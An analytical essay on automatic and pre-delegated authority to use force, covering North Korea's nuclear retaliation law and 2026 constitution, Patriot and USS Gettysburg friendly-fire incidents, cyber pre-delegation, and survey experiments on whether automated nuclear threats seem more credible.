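Unlike Iran's general instructions to its isolated units, which were probably secret, North Korea's rule for retaliating after an attack on its nuclear command is public. It orders a nuclear strike if an enemy kills the country's leader, Kim Jong Un, and is part of an ordinary law from 2022. News reports in May 2026 wrongly described it as part of a new constitution. The constitution added a different provision, which lets Kim delegate authority over nuclear weapons to a command body.

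### The 2022 law and the 2026 constitution

North Korea's parliament, the Supreme People's Assembly, adopted the law on 8 September 2022 to replace one from 2013. The state news agency, KCNA, published it the next day as *Law on DPRK's Policy on Nuclear Forces Promulgated* (2022). Article 3 gives Kim Jong Un sole command and creates a "state nuclear forces command organisation" to assist him. It also orders that a nuclear strike "shall be launched automatically and immediately" if the command and control system "is placed in danger owing to an attack by hostile forces". The Arms Control Association's *North Korea Passes Nuclear Law* identified this provision as new.

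The same words were in the news again in 2026. *North Korea updates constitution to require automatic nuclear strike* (Sinkewicz, 2026) relayed a claim from The Telegraph that the constitution now required the strike, and *North Korea changes constitution to trigger nuclear strike* (Aris, 2026) reported much the same. The News, a Pakistani newspaper, correctly attributed the sentence to Article 3 of the nuclear policy law but called that article "revised", although its wording matches the 2022 text apart from small translation differences. Article 3 of the constitution is about citizenship, according to the translation by Pyongyang Examiner (2026), *Constitution of the Democratic People’s Republic of Korea (2026)*.

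The Institute for the Study of War's *North Korea’s Constitutional Amendments Cement the Regime’s Strategic Posture* (2026) compares Article 89 of the constitution, which covers nuclear command, with the 2023 version. The 2023 version gave Kim command of all the armed forces without mentioning nuclear weapons. The new article explicitly gives him command of the nuclear forces and adds that he "may also delegate authority to use nuclear forces to the state nuclear command organization". Article 89 does not order an automatic strike, and the word "may" lets Kim decide whether to delegate.

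Analysts disagree about how much this changed. The institute calls it North Korea's first mention of delegation in nuclear command. 38 North's *Quick Take*, from an American website that specialises in North Korea, argues that the clause probably just publicises years-old plans that the 2022 law already contained. Both views are reasonable. The 2022 law implies that somebody or something will fire without a new order from Kim, but its automatic clause does not name who would take over his authority, whereas Article 89 does.

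South Korea's unification ministry released the constitution in early May. North Korea did not post the text until 11 November, when it appeared on the propaganda website Naenara with a note dating the amendments to 23 March. This version includes the delegation clause, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *North Korea unveils revised constitution reflecting 'two hostile states' policy*. North Korea had published the 2022 law within a day, but this time it waited nearly eight months, leaving South Korea to publicise a provision that was supposedly meant to deter it.

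### What the two clauses leave open

The table breaks both clauses into the parts of an authorisation rule.

| Part | Automatic clause, 2022 | Delegation clause, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | A hostile attack puts nuclear command and control "in danger" | None; Kim may delegate when he chooses |
| Evidence required | Unstated | Unstated |
| Holder of authority | Unstated | The nuclear command body, if Kim delegates |
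| Permitted action | A nuclear strike under a plan "decided in advance" | Use of nuclear forces, without listed targets |
| Veto | Unstated | Unstated |
| Expiry | Unstated | Unstated |

The secret operation plan may fill many of these gaps, but an enemy can read only the published words.

The trigger is a hostile attack that puts the command system "in danger", although headlines described it as Kim's death. The clause would not apply if he died of a heart attack. If a conventional bomb destroyed one of several radio stations that carry nuclear orders, the clause arguably would apply, even if Kim were alive and could use the other stations. "In danger" might also cover missiles still in flight, or a cyber intrusion that has not yet disabled anything.

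The law separately lists five situations in which North Korea may use nuclear weapons. One is an imminent attack on the nuclear command body, according to CSIS's *North Korea States It Will Never Give Up Nuclear Weapons*. Kim may therefore choose to strike before an expected attack, whereas the automatic clause requires an attack that has already endangered the command system. Officers under pressure could easily confuse the two conditions, particularly if the wider doctrine is to start a war with nuclear weapons on signs that an enemy is about to attack, as Watanabe (2024) interprets it in *North Korea’s Doctrine of Nuclear Preemption*.

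Someone also has to judge whether the trigger has been met. In APLN's *The Nuclear Force Policy Law*, Lee Sangkyu, a South Korean defence researcher, describes North Korea's early warning as weak and expects nuclear decisions to fall to Kim and the command body. But the clause is supposed to work when Kim and that body are under attack. If the body's members were meeting with Kim when the bombs fell, as Iran's senior officials were meeting with Ali Khamenei, the judgement would pass to whoever was on duty elsewhere.

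The law is a little more specific about targets. The strike should destroy the hostile forces, including "the starting point of provocation and the command", in the translation quoted by Morning Star's *North Korean parliament passes law allowing first use of nuclear weapons*. The starting point could be an air base in South Korea, an American base in Japan, or a submarine whose position nobody in North Korea knows. Planners cannot know in advance which of these an attack will come from, so they must either choose the targets beforehand and risk hitting a country that took no part, or leave the choice to surviving officers with very little information.

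The clause also doesn't give anyone a veto. The law reserves all decisive powers over nuclear weapons to Kim, so he could presumably stop a strike if he were alive and could reach the missile units. But the clause calls for the strike "immediately", which leaves him little time, and the damage that triggered the rule might also have cut him off from those units.

### What "automatically" could mean

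Read most literally, the clause means that a machine would launch the missiles. Lee thinks it probably refers to something like Russia's Perimeter system, and that reading it as advance authority for officers may go too far. He says North Korea will probably try to build such a system in the long term, depending on its technology, but gives no evidence that it already has one. Former Soviet officials disagree about whether Perimeter could launch without people, so the comparison doesn't settle what role people would have.

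No public evidence shows that North Korea has a machine that can order or carry out a nuclear launch. For *North Korean Nuclear Command and Control* (2022), Smith and Bernstein interviewed more than twenty government and outside specialists shortly before the law appeared. Most doubted that a "dead hand" was workable for North Korea, though the study did not rule it out. At a party congress in February 2026, Kim called for more use of AI in national defence, according to the Institute for the Study of War, but that does not show that North Korea has an automated launch system.

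"Automatically" could also mean that officers who find that the trigger has been met must fire according to the plan without waiting for an order. This would be pre-delegation with very little discretion, and it would need only sealed orders and working codes. The 2026 clause makes this interpretation somewhat more likely, because a government with a reliable machine would have less need to let its leader delegate authority to a committee.

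Smith and Bernstein use "automaticity" in another sense. They imagine a recorded order that Kim could send to every unit at once if he feared that an attack was about to kill him. Kim would keep personal control, but the order would not go out if the first bomb killed him before he sent it.

Any of these arrangements would depend on how North Korea stores its weapons. Smith and Bernstein suggest that a leader worried about control might keep warheads and missiles at separate sites under separate chains of command. Crews would then have to bring them together before a launch, so North Korea probably could not respond "immediately" from peacetime storage. The 2022 law does, however, call for forces that are ready to launch in any circumstances. If North Korea keeps assembled weapons in the field, the rule is more believable, but a local commander could also more easily fire by mistake.

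### The threat to launchers and leaders

South Korea has no nuclear weapons, so it plans to counter North Korea's with precise conventional weapons. Under a plan called Kill Chain, it would destroy North Korean missile launchers if a nuclear attack seemed imminent. A second plan, Korea Massive Punishment and Retaliation, targets North Korea's leadership and main military facilities. According to *New North Korea law outlines nuclear arms use, including preemptive strikes*, Kim cited Kill Chain as a sign of worsening security when the law passed. Lee thinks the automatic clause is meant to deter South Korea from carrying out the second plan.

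The South Korean threat depends on Kim's personal control of the weapons. In *North Korea's Nuclear Doctrine*, Han (2026) estimates that North Korea has 60 to 100 nuclear weapons and can make enough material for 7 to 18 more each year. If a surprise attack destroyed 90 per cent of an arsenal of 60, the six remaining weapons would be enough to devastate Seoul. But if only Kim could order their use and the attack also killed him, they might stay unused.

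Dispersing the weapons creates a related problem. The Institute for the Study of War expects North Korea to protect its missiles by moving them around, and notes that a launcher hidden in a remote area may lose contact with headquarters. Its crew could then survive the attack but have no authority to respond. The institute thinks delegation could help but would not be enough by itself.

Some analysts also connect the constitutional change to events abroad. Andrei Lankov, a historian at Kookmin University in Seoul, told The News that "Iran was the wake-up call". Bulin, in *North Koreaʼs constitution includes a mechanism for an automatic nuclear strike*, also points to the American capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, in January 2026. The connection is plausible, since the assembly met 23 days after Khamenei's death.

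The link to Iran remains an inference, however. The automatic clause predates the war in Iran by more than three years, and Lankov acknowledged that the policy may have existed before. The delegation clause may also be older than the war. The published constitution seems to combine revisions from October 2024, January 2025 and March 2026, according to 38 North's *Paving the Way for Hostile Coexistence?* (2026), and state media released few details of any of them. South Korea's plans explain the clause well enough without Iran. Khamenei's death may still have persuaded Kim to adopt it, or to take an existing plan more seriously, but Kim has not publicly given that as a reason.

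### A deterrent that could fire by mistake

A public rule like this may deter an attempt on Kim's life, and its vague trigger may also deter lesser attacks. Chad O'Carroll, founder of the news service NK News, thought the law was probably meant to make American and South Korean planners hesitate over a much wider range of actions than before.

But a threat to answer one damaged antenna with nuclear weapons is hard to believe. An enemy may conclude that the rule covers only an attack on Kim himself, and that it can safely raid a communications site. If a North Korean officer then takes the law literally, the raid starts a nuclear war.

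South Korea's plans add to the danger. Suppose North Korea moves its missiles out of their shelters because it fears an attack. South Korea sees this, concludes that a launch is imminent and carries out Kill Chain. Its bombs hit launchers and a communications post, and the surviving units lose contact with Pyongyang. Both sides have followed their published plans for responding to an attack, although neither had decided to start a war. Jun Bong-geun, a professor at South Korea's diplomatic academy, warns in APLN's *Comparing North Korea’s Nuclear Forces Policy Laws* that such a clash between the two doctrines raises the risk of nuclear use through accident or misperception.

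A missile officer could also mistake a failed phone line for an attack, especially during a military exercise. The law requires a hostile attack, but an officer who has lost contact with Pyongyang cannot see what cut the line. Suppose he puts the chance of a real attack on the leadership that day at 1 per cent. Such an attack would cut his line nine times in ten, while an ordinary fault would cut it on 3 per cent of days. If the line goes dead, the chance that the leadership is under attack rises to about 23 per cent. If he had started from 10 per cent because American bombers were exercising nearby, it would rise to about 77 per cent.

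His conclusion therefore depends heavily on what he believed before the line failed. If the killing of Khamenei convinced North Korean officers that the United States is likely to attack their leaders without warning, it also made them more likely to misread a fault or an exercise as an attack.

Training might reduce this risk. Han sees North Korea's simulated nuclear strikes as evidence of advanced skill in authenticating orders, whereas Jun expects the country's command and safety systems to be poor by any standard. Exercises mostly show how units behave when an order arrives, so they reveal little about what those units would do if none came.

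### Why Kim has reason to fear delegating

Kim can prepare for his own death only by giving other people power while he is alive. Smith and Bernstein compare several ways to do this, each of which could threaten his rule.

Kim Jong Un could name a political successor to take over nuclear command. Most of the specialists Smith and Bernstein interviewed thought his sister, Kim Yo Jong, was the most likely choice. But a named heir gives discontented officials someone to gather around, and foreign governments someone to bargain with. Smith and Bernstein suggest that the United States and South Korea might offer the heir a safe exit in return for holding fire. The heir might also decline to retaliate simply to survive.

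Kim could instead give military commanders conditional authority to launch. This would suit dispersed missile units, but he would have to trust their commanders, and he has replaced senior officers much more often than his father or grandfather did. It would also imply that other people are fit to make the country's gravest decision, which might lead his subordinates to question his control over other decisions.

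The published rules seem designed to avoid these costs. An "automatic" strike follows Kim's own plan, so nobody officially replaces him. He appoints the members of the command body named in Article 89, and the article lets him decide whether and when to give them authority. The same constitution also increases his power in other ways, such as letting him veto laws and removing the assembly's power to dismiss him.

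Keeping the choice to himself, however, leaves Kim exposed to a surprise attack, because he may be killed before he delegates if he waits for clear signs of danger. Delegating early would leave him with subordinates who could use nuclear weapons without his order. An enemy cannot tell from the constitution whether he has already delegated, and the Institute for the Study of War considers it unclear whether he would be willing to do so in practice. Smith and Bernstein argue that North Korea cannot credibly claim both that Kim alone controls the weapons and that they will be used if he is killed.

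Kim might compromise by delegating only some weapons. Smith and Bernstein see some evidence that North Korea is considering giving a few elite units authority over short-range missiles near the front, while Kim keeps the long-range ones that could reach the United States. That would limit the number of officers he has to trust. But the weapons outside his direct control would be the ones closest to the fighting, in units whose communications are most likely to fail.

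Some of the specialists suggested a riskier arrangement for submarines, in which captains would go to sea with orders to launch unless they received a "no-go" message within a set time. Kim would keep a veto, but if a submarine's radio failed, its captain would be under orders to launch. Other specialists thought North Korea would find this too dangerous.

Kim's refusal to name a successor would also make a nuclear war harder to stop. In Iran, the president's order to stop attacking neighbouring countries had little effect on commanders who had answered only to Khamenei. If Kim were killed, nobody would have clear authority to order the remaining missile units to cease fire. Smith and Bernstein warn that rival factions could each control some of the weapons.

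## Automatic engagement in missile defence and cyber defence

Since 1984, the United States Army has had Patriot batteries, which shoot down aircraft and missiles and, in automatic mode, fire unless somebody stops them. Under a standing authorisation rule, the crew can veto an engagement but may have about a minute to do so. In 2003 Patriot missiles killed three airmen on their own side, and the inquiries that followed provide some of the best public evidence on letting machines carry out decisions made in advance. Cyber attacks can do damage even faster, and defenders often don't know who is attacking.

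### How a Patriot battery engages a target

Engineers and commanders make the first decisions long before a target appears. They load the criteria that the computer uses to distinguish a missile from an aircraft, enter the codes for recognising friendly aircraft, and choose an operating mode. Rules of engagement specify what the crew may shoot at and whose permission it needs.

When the radar picks up an object, the computer classifies it by its flight path and other features. In a check known as identification friend or foe (IFF), the battery also sends a coded signal that a friendly aircraft should answer automatically. An object that is descending towards the battery and does not answer may look like a missile.

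Hawley (2017) explains in *Patriot Wars* that the Patriot system fires in semi-automatic mode only after an operator authorises it, while in automatic mode it fires unless an operator halts the engagement. In both modes, the operator can still abort the interceptor in flight.

A missile defence crew has little time to act. Course slides from MIT OpenCourseWare (2004) list flight times of three to four minutes for the Iraqi Al Samoud missile and six to seven minutes for the longer-range Al Hussein. The crew has only part of that time, because the radar must first find the missile and the interceptor must then reach it.

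Hawley, an Army psychologist who worked on Patriot for more than 35 years, traces Patriot's automatic mode to Safeguard, a 1970s American system for stopping nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Safeguard would have encountered few friendly objects there, and the United States would have tolerated many mistakes in a nuclear war. Patriot operates at lower altitudes, among aircraft returning to base, so the Army initially told crews not to use the automatic mode. Crews began using it against Iraqi missiles in 1991 because ballistic missile engagements are too fast and complex for a person to direct each step, and the Army came to rely on it.

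### The British Tornado

On the night of 22 March 2003, early in the invasion of Iraq, a British Tornado was descending towards its base in Kuwait. A Patriot crew watching for ballistic missiles saw a symbol for an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars, coming straight at them. They checked for a friendly reply, received none, and fired, killing both men in the aircraft.

The British inquiry, summarised in the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), found that the Patriot crew had about one minute to decide. The Cove, an Australian Army professional education website, puts the time from classification to destruction at three minutes. If the crew had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its flight path changed. But the US Army had trained them to react quickly and trust the system, with a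 focus on generic threats instead of false alarms.

The crew had followed their rules of engagement. The inquiry criticised those rules and the classification criteria, which covered anti-radiation missiles worldwide instead of the few that Iraq might have. The criteria were so broad that a Tornado coming in to land met them.

Identification failed for more mundane reasons. The Tornado's encrypted IFF had probably lost power without a warning in the cockpit. The battery could have checked an unencrypted code that all coalition aircraft used, but it had not loaded the codes. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so it had to reach headquarters through a neighbouring battery's radio. The battery's crew treated the lack of an answer as a sign that the aircraft was hostile, and a North Korean officer could make the same mistake with a dead phone line.

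American investigators concluded that the crew had fired in "perceived self-defense" and found no negligence, according to the American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004). They attributed the misidentification to the failed transponder. The British findings are more useful for drafting an authorisation rule, because they show that a crew can kill people on its own side while following a badly written rule for when to fire.

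### The Navy F/A-18

After the Tornado was shot down, commanders wanted a second look at each target before firing. By Hawley's account, they left the computers in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby, so nothing could fire until someone made a launcher ready. On 2 April the system reported a ballistic missile that did not exist, apparently because of electromagnetic interference. The officer directing the battalion ordered the batteries to make their launchers ready, intending only to prepare, but the batteries were still in automatic mode and the first available launcher fired. The interceptor, searching for a ballistic missile with its own seeker, found an American F/A-18 and killed the pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White.

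In this version, the new safeguard caused the accident by turning a routine order to get ready into an order to fire.

The launch was deliberate according to the military's public summary, but almost accidental in Hawley's account. The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) reports that, according to the summary, two batteries and the command centre all mistook the jet for a missile, grew more confident because their reports matched, and launched two missiles on the centre's order. Hawley led the Army's research into the human causes and discussed the case with the investigators, but he had also warned against the automatic mode since 1992. The summary does not explain how an aircraft came to look like a much faster missile.

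If the summary is right, a rule requiring two batteries to agree would not have saved White. Suppose each battery wrongly reports a missile on one day in a thousand. If their errors are independent, both will be wrong on the same day about once in a million days. But if half of each battery's errors come from a cause that affects both, such as interference or shared software, both batteries will be wrong together about once in 2,000 days.

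### Nine missiles and 41,000 flights

Patriot performed its main task in Iraq. The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, reported that batteries engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they were defending. It judged eight of the engagements successful and the ninth probably so. None of the nine caused damage or casualties. The batteries did not engage another six missiles because of where they were going to land, according to Arms Control Today's *Patriot Scorecard Mixed; PAC-3 Use Limited*.

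But coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties in the same month, and some sixty batteries may have observed them millions of times. Even an extremely low error rate, two in perhaps millions of observations, meant that two of the eleven American engagements hit friendly aircraft. The Defense Science Board concluded that a largely automatic protocol suited a heavy missile attack, but that operators needed more control in Iraq, where there were thousands of friendly flights for every enemy missile.

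Despite his criticism, Hawley thinks near-autonomous operation is clearly necessary against a large salvo, because operators who insisted on checking each target could not keep up. Patriot's problem was that its automatic mode was mostly all or nothing and gave operators few points at which to influence an engagement.

After White's death, the Air Force took away the Patriot batteries' authority to fire, even in self-defence. Crews needed specific Air Force permission for each shot, and that permission often could not arrive in time to stop a ballistic missile. Hawley writes that this effectively took Patriot out of the war, although by luck Iraq had no more missiles for it to stop. The Army later added more oversight of decisions to fire and taught crews to question the computer's classifications. But it did not make training much longer, and as of 2017 similar mistakes still occurred in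 tests when events did not follow the script. British commanders ordered changes for aircraft, including an IFF check with a control authority after every take-off.

### USS Gettysburg

A captain who decides for himself can make the same mistake. Late on 21 December 2024, the American cruiser Gettysburg fired on two F/A-18s returning to their aircraft carrier in the Red Sea, mistaking them for anti-ship missiles launched by the Houthis, the Yemeni movement it was fighting. It shot down the first jet, whose crew ejected and survived. The missile fired at the second passed one or two plane lengths behind it.

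TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* reports that the Navy's investigation, released a year later, held the ship's captain responsible for a decision that was wrong given all the information available to him. The investigation also found that the ship's IFF equipment had been failing and that the sailors on watch did not know it was out of action. The Navy then found IFF software problems on other ships too. An automatic mode using the same data could easily have fired as well, and having a person in charge did not fix the underlying fault.

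The chance to call off the attack did not help much either, because a veto has to take effect before the weapon reaches its target. The two launches came within about a minute of each other, and a voice on the radio called, "Stop shooting at us." But the officer in charge of the watch did not order a cease-fire for almost five minutes, according to Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025).

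### Why intercepting a missile differs from retaliating

Even with these accidents, authorising defensive fire in advance is easier to justify than authorising retaliation in advance. Almost any defender will want to shoot down an incoming missile, so interception does not have the credibility problem of a retaliatory threat. Air defence is automatic because people are slow, not because anyone doubts their resolve, so giving a person a veto slows the response without making the defence less credible.

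Interception also requires simpler evidence than retaliation. A battery has to identify an object and calculate where it is going, whereas a retaliating state has to know who launched it and often why. An interceptor hits a weapon that the attacker has already used. It normally kills nobody on the attacker's side and does not damage the attacker's territory, so it gives the attacker little new reason to escalate. An operator who spots an error soon enough can also make the interceptor miss, but a retaliatory strike cannot be undone once it has landed.

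Much of this changes if there are people in the target. In January 2020, a few hours after Iran fired missiles at American forces in Iraq, an Iranian air-defence crew shot down a Ukrainian airliner leaving Tehran and killed all 176 people on board. The head of the Revolutionary Guards' Aerospace Force, Amir Ali Hajizadeh, said the operator had mistaken the plane for a cruise missile, could not reach his superiors, and had ten seconds to decide. If the operator had hit an American military aircraft, his mistake might have restarted the fighting.

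### Golden Dome and interceptors in orbit

Golden Dome, the American missile shield that Donald Trump ordered in January 2025, would leave even less time. His order calls for interceptors in orbit that can hit a missile in its boost phase, while its engines are still burning. This phase lasts roughly three minutes for a solid-fuelled intercontinental missile. If sensors took 45 seconds to detect and track the missile, and the interceptor needed two minutes to reach it, somebody would have about 15 seconds to decide whether to fire.

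There would hardly be time to reach the president, so either an officer on duty would need pre-delegated authority or software would have to fire on a preset trigger. Trump's order does not specify who should hold the authority.

A trigger for orbital interceptors would also be harder to write than one for a Patriot battery. A rocket rising from another country might be carrying a satellite or making a test flight, and its path may not show early on where it is going. If no attack was under way, shooting it down would destroy another state's property, possibly above that state's own territory. Drafters could reduce this risk by requiring several simultaneous launches before the system fires. But the system would then ignore a single missile, which might come from North Korea or an unauthorised launch, and which a limited shield has the best chance of stopping.

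The order also calls for ways to defeat missiles before launch. Destroying a missile on the ground is an attack on another country, so the arguments for pre-authorising interceptors do not apply.

### American authority for cyber operations

Feaver and Geers give several reasons why a government might pre-delegate authority for cyber operations. Malicious code can do its damage before a commander has gathered the evidence, and it may exploit a flaw that nobody knew about. Few political leaders understand the technical choices, but a president could at least decide calmly in advance what results he wanted and leave the methods to specialists.

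Speed may matter less in cyber defence than it first appears. An attacker may need months to work its way into a network, and defenders have many chances to notice. A serious counterattack also takes long preparation. An order to strike back within seconds is therefore useful only if the military has already broken into the right foreign networks, and the foreign government might take that intrusion for the start of an attack.

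American presidents have differed on how much authority to delegate for cyber operations. In October 2012 Barack Obama signed Presidential Policy Directive 20, which Edward Snowden, a former intelligence contractor, leaked the following year. The directive required the president's specific approval for any cyber operation likely to have "significant consequences", such as deaths, serious damage or retaliation against the United States.

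If there was no time to obtain approval, the directive let the defence secretary act without it against an imminent or ongoing attack, to prevent loss of life or lasting national damage, if ordinary network defence would not be enough. The action had to be non-lethal, limited in scope, and unlikely to have significant consequences. Like Eisenhower's nuclear instructions, this was pre-delegation with a stated trigger and a short list of permitted actions, though for far less destructive weapons.

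In 2018 Trump replaced it with National Security Presidential Memorandum 13. The text is classified, but the Pentagon's general counsel, Paul Ney, said in 2020 that it allowed the president to delegate "well-defined authorities" to the defence secretary for time-sensitive cyber operations. Trump's national security adviser, John Bolton, said that the United States was no longer restricted as it had been under Obama. A defence law passed in the summer of 2018 also allowed Cyber Command, the military's cyber force, to disrupt systematic cyber attack campaigns by Russia, China, North Korea or Iran once the top American leadership had found that one was under way. According to press reports in 2022, the Biden administration revised the memorandum but kept most of the delegation.

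As Ney described it, the 2018 policy moved approval from the president to people below him. That saves days or weeks of meetings between departments, but an official still considers each operation. The policy does not delegate execution to a machine, and a false alarm does not set off an operation.

### Attribution and spillover

How much a cyber defender needs to know before acting depends on what it plans to do. The table builds on responses that Feaver and Geers discuss.

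| Response | What the defender must know | Who suffers from a mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Discard the harmful traffic | That the traffic is harmful | Legitimate users who lose their connection |
| Stop the hostile program on the computer sending it | Which computer that is | The computer's owner, who may be another victim |
| Shut that computer down | What else it does | Anyone who depends on it, such as hospital patients |
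| Retaliate against a state | Which government ordered the attack | A country that had no part in it |

In cyber defence, blocking harmful traffic is the nearest equivalent to intercepting a missile. The defender doesn't need to know who sent the traffic or why, and system administrators generally already have the authority to block it. The responses further down the table require more knowledge than a Patriot crew needs, and the evidence is usually worse. Feaver and Geers note that most investigations end at an abandoned computer that somebody else had hacked.

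Circumstantial evidence can also mislead. In February 1998, while the United States was preparing to bomb Iraq, intruders broke into American military computers, and officials suspected the Iraqi government. The intruders turned out to be two teenagers in California and a young Israeli who had helped them. An automatic rule that took account of the political situation would have been more likely to identify Iraq as the source.

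Spying also complicates a trigger, because an intruder who wants to steal secrets may enter a network the same way as one who wants to disable it. A rule that counts any intrusion into a nuclear command network as an attack will trigger a response to ordinary espionage, while a rule that requires damage first may not trigger one until the network can no longer respond.

The response can also spread beyond its target. In 2017 Russian military hackers released the NotPetya malware through Ukrainian accounting software. It spread to companies around the world, including the Danish shipping firm Maersk, and caused damage that the White House estimated at about $10 billion. Russia had months to plan that attack, but an automated system would have to estimate the likely spread of its counterattack in seconds, on a network its designers might never have seen.

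Snowden claimed in 2014 that the National Security Agency was developing a program called MonsterMind that could strike back at cyber attacks without human involvement. He worried that an attacker in one country could make its attack appear to come from another, and that the program might then hit a hospital there. The agency has not confirmed that the program existed.

### When two automated defences meet

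In a third Patriot incident in 2003, a Patriot radar locked on to an American F-16. The pilot mistook it for an enemy air-defence radar and fired a missile at it. Nobody was hurt. The Defense Science Board lists this incident, along with the two in which Patriots shot down aircraft, as a failure of identification. The pilot made the final decision, but he relied on a warning receiver that could not show why the radar was tracking him.

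Erskine and Miller (2026), in *Computer says, “war”?*, consider the same problem between hostile states. They suggest that encounters between autonomous underwater or aerial vehicles, or automated responses to cyber attacks, could escalate until a machine had in effect started a war. Watson, in *Algorithmic Speed and the Future of Lethality*, similarly expects systems that interact at sea, in the air, in space and in cyberspace to produce feedback that nobody fully controls. Neither work describes an actual war that began this way.

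Such feedback occurred in 2011 between two Amazon sellers who used software to price a biology textbook, *The Making of a Fly*. One seller's program set its price at 0.9983 times the other's, to be slightly cheaper. The second seller's program set its price at about 1.27 times the first's, perhaps because that seller had better customer ratings and planned to buy the cheaper copy if anyone ordered. Each rule made sense alone, but together they raised the price by about 27 per cent in every round, until the book cost more than $23 million.

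Military software could follow a similar pattern. Suppose A's program answers each cyber attack with one 1.3 times as severe, to discourage further attacks, while B's answers with one 0.9 times as severe. B's government might consider its rule restrained, but each full round makes the exchange 1.17 times as severe, so after fifteen rounds it is more than ten times as severe. If B's figure were 0.7, the exchange would gradually die down. B cannot predict whether the exchange will escalate or die down, because A's figure is secret.

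Financial markets use automatic pauses as a partial remedy. During the "flash crash" of May 2010, American share prices fell sharply within minutes as trading programs reacted to one another, and an automatic five-second pause in one futures market helped to halt the fall. No outside authority can impose such a pause on two hostile states, but each state could build one into its own software, for example by requiring a person's approval after the second automatic response. Feaver and Geers mention that Washington and Moscow set up a direct line in 2013 for crises caused by cyber attacks. Officials could use it to establish that an attack was a mistake, but only if their programs paused long enough for them to call.

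## Whether automation and prior commitment make threats believable

Air-defence crews use automatic modes for speed, but a state would automate a nuclear threat because its enemy might find the threat more believable if a machine, rather than a president, would carry it out. There is almost no historical data on this, so the evidence comes from surveys and mathematical models. Schwartz and Horowitz asked British citizens and Members of Parliament how they would react to an automated Russian threat. Sawada and colleagues modelled a state that commits itself to sending certain signals of its resolve but stays free to decide whether to fight.

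### The Estonia scenario

Respondents read about an imagined crisis in 2030. Russia, still led by Vladimir Putin and holding a large nuclear arsenal, has invaded Estonia, a NATO member that Britain has promised to help defend. Putin publicly threatens to launch "at least one nuclear weapon" at targets in Britain and other European countries if NATO uses missiles or strike aircraft against his forces in Estonia.

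One group read that Putin "would make the final decision whether or not to use nuclear weapons". The other read that Russia's AI systems would launch a weapon automatically if its early-warning systems detected a NATO missile launch or strike aircraft, and that "a computer—rather than Putin" would make the final decision. Both groups read that British and American intelligence agencies had confirmed Putin's order, and the second group also read that they had confirmed the launch system was on.

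Schwartz and Horowitz measured credibility by asking respondents for the percentage chance that Russia would use a nuclear weapon if NATO crossed Putin's line. They measured effectiveness by asking whether respondents would support Britain and its allies in crossing it. The two can differ, since someone may believe the threat and still think Estonia is worth the risk. Respondents also judged how likely Russia was to use a nuclear weapon by mistake if NATO did not cross the line.

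Before collecting any answers, Schwartz and Horowitz registered six predictions. They expected respondents to think that automation made the threat more credible, more effective and more likely to cause an accident. They also expected automation to backfire on Russia in the longer run, by making people see Russia as more threatening, support higher military spending and become less willing to give up Britain's nuclear weapons.

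### Results among the British public

In the first study, 800 citizens each read one version in September 2023. Those who read the automated version put the chance of nuclear use 12.3 percentage points higher on average than those who read the human version. They were also more likely to strongly oppose crossing the line, at 20 per cent against 10.9 per cent. Between 42 and 47 per cent still supported crossing it, so part of the increase in strong opposition probably came from people who would not have supported intervention anyway.

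The predicted costs to Russia did not appear. Automation had no significant effect on how threatening Russia seemed or on support for military spending or disarmament. Schwartz and Horowitz think automation could add little because any explicit nuclear threat had already made people fearful.

But automation also raised the perceived risk of a mistaken launch by more than 13 points, which could cancel most of the gain in credibility under the algebra introduced earlier. Suppose a nuclear strike would be nine times as bad for NATO as success in Estonia would be good. NATO then does better to hold back only if the chance of a strike after intervening is above 10 per cent plus nine-tenths of the chance of a strike if it stays out. Automation raised the chance of a strike after intervening by 12.3 points, but it also raised the chance of a strike if NATO stays out by 13, which raised the level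 needed to deter NATO by nearly 12.

Respondents evidently did not reason this way, since opposition to intervening grew. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that fear of an accident may itself encourage a target to back down. But the accidents in their survey question could happen even if NATO respected the line, so backing down would remove the danger only if Russia then switched the system off.

The second study, with about 1,060 citizens in February 2024, dropped the sentences about who would make the final decision, because a real system might well include an override. Respondents still found the automated threat more credible. They were also less willing to cross the line, but that difference was no longer statistically significant. The loss of significance does not show that dropping the sentences mattered, because the two studies' estimates may be close. In *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot*,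 an article for a wider audience, Schwartz and Horowitz (2026) reported that credibility among the public rose by over 13 points.

### Results among Members of Parliament

The third study surveyed 117 Members of Parliament in October 2024, using the milder wording. Because the sample was small, each member read both versions, in random order. Members were about nine percentage points less likely to support crossing the line when the threat was automated, a difference of roughly ten people.

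The members did not, however, find the automated threat more believable. They put the chance of nuclear use at about 39 per cent in both versions, and they did not think an accident significantly more likely under automation. This counts against the theory that automation makes people back down by making the threat more believable.

Schwartz and Horowitz offer two explanations. Members may have given the same best guess for both threats but felt less sure of it for the machine, which is unfamiliar and impossible to reason with, and so backed down to avoid the worst outcome. Or they may have thought that an unprecedented machine would give them a better excuse to offer voters for backing down. The study tested neither explanation. The first requires members to dislike uncertainty itself, because an estimate of 39 per cent implies the same expected loss however sure they are of it.

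The design may also have contributed to the result, because anyone who read both versions could see what the researchers had changed and may have felt that the change ought to matter. Schwartz and Horowitz cite methodological research suggesting that this seldom distorts results, but a shift of about ten people is small enough that the study needs repeating with another parliament.

In their later article, they call the effects "meaningful but modest". That seems fair for the public, whose belief in the threat rose in both studies. The results for the politicians, who are closer to the actual decision, show a change in what they would do but not the change in belief that was meant to cause it.

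### What the experiment could not test

The scenario told respondents that intelligence had confirmed the system was on, which removed the main practical difficulty. A real government would have Putin's announcement and secret reports of uncertain quality. Schwartz and Horowitz chose to test both threats in a strong form and left uncertainty to future research.

The confirmation also gave respondents information about Putin. A leader who would switch on such a machine must care deeply about winning or be unusually reckless. Respondents may therefore have raised their estimates because of what the decision revealed about him, rather than because he had lost the power to hold back. If so, another alarming step, such as moving warheads to the front, might have had a similar effect. An experiment could separate these explanations by adding a third version in which Putin takes a comparably risky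 step but keeps the final decision.

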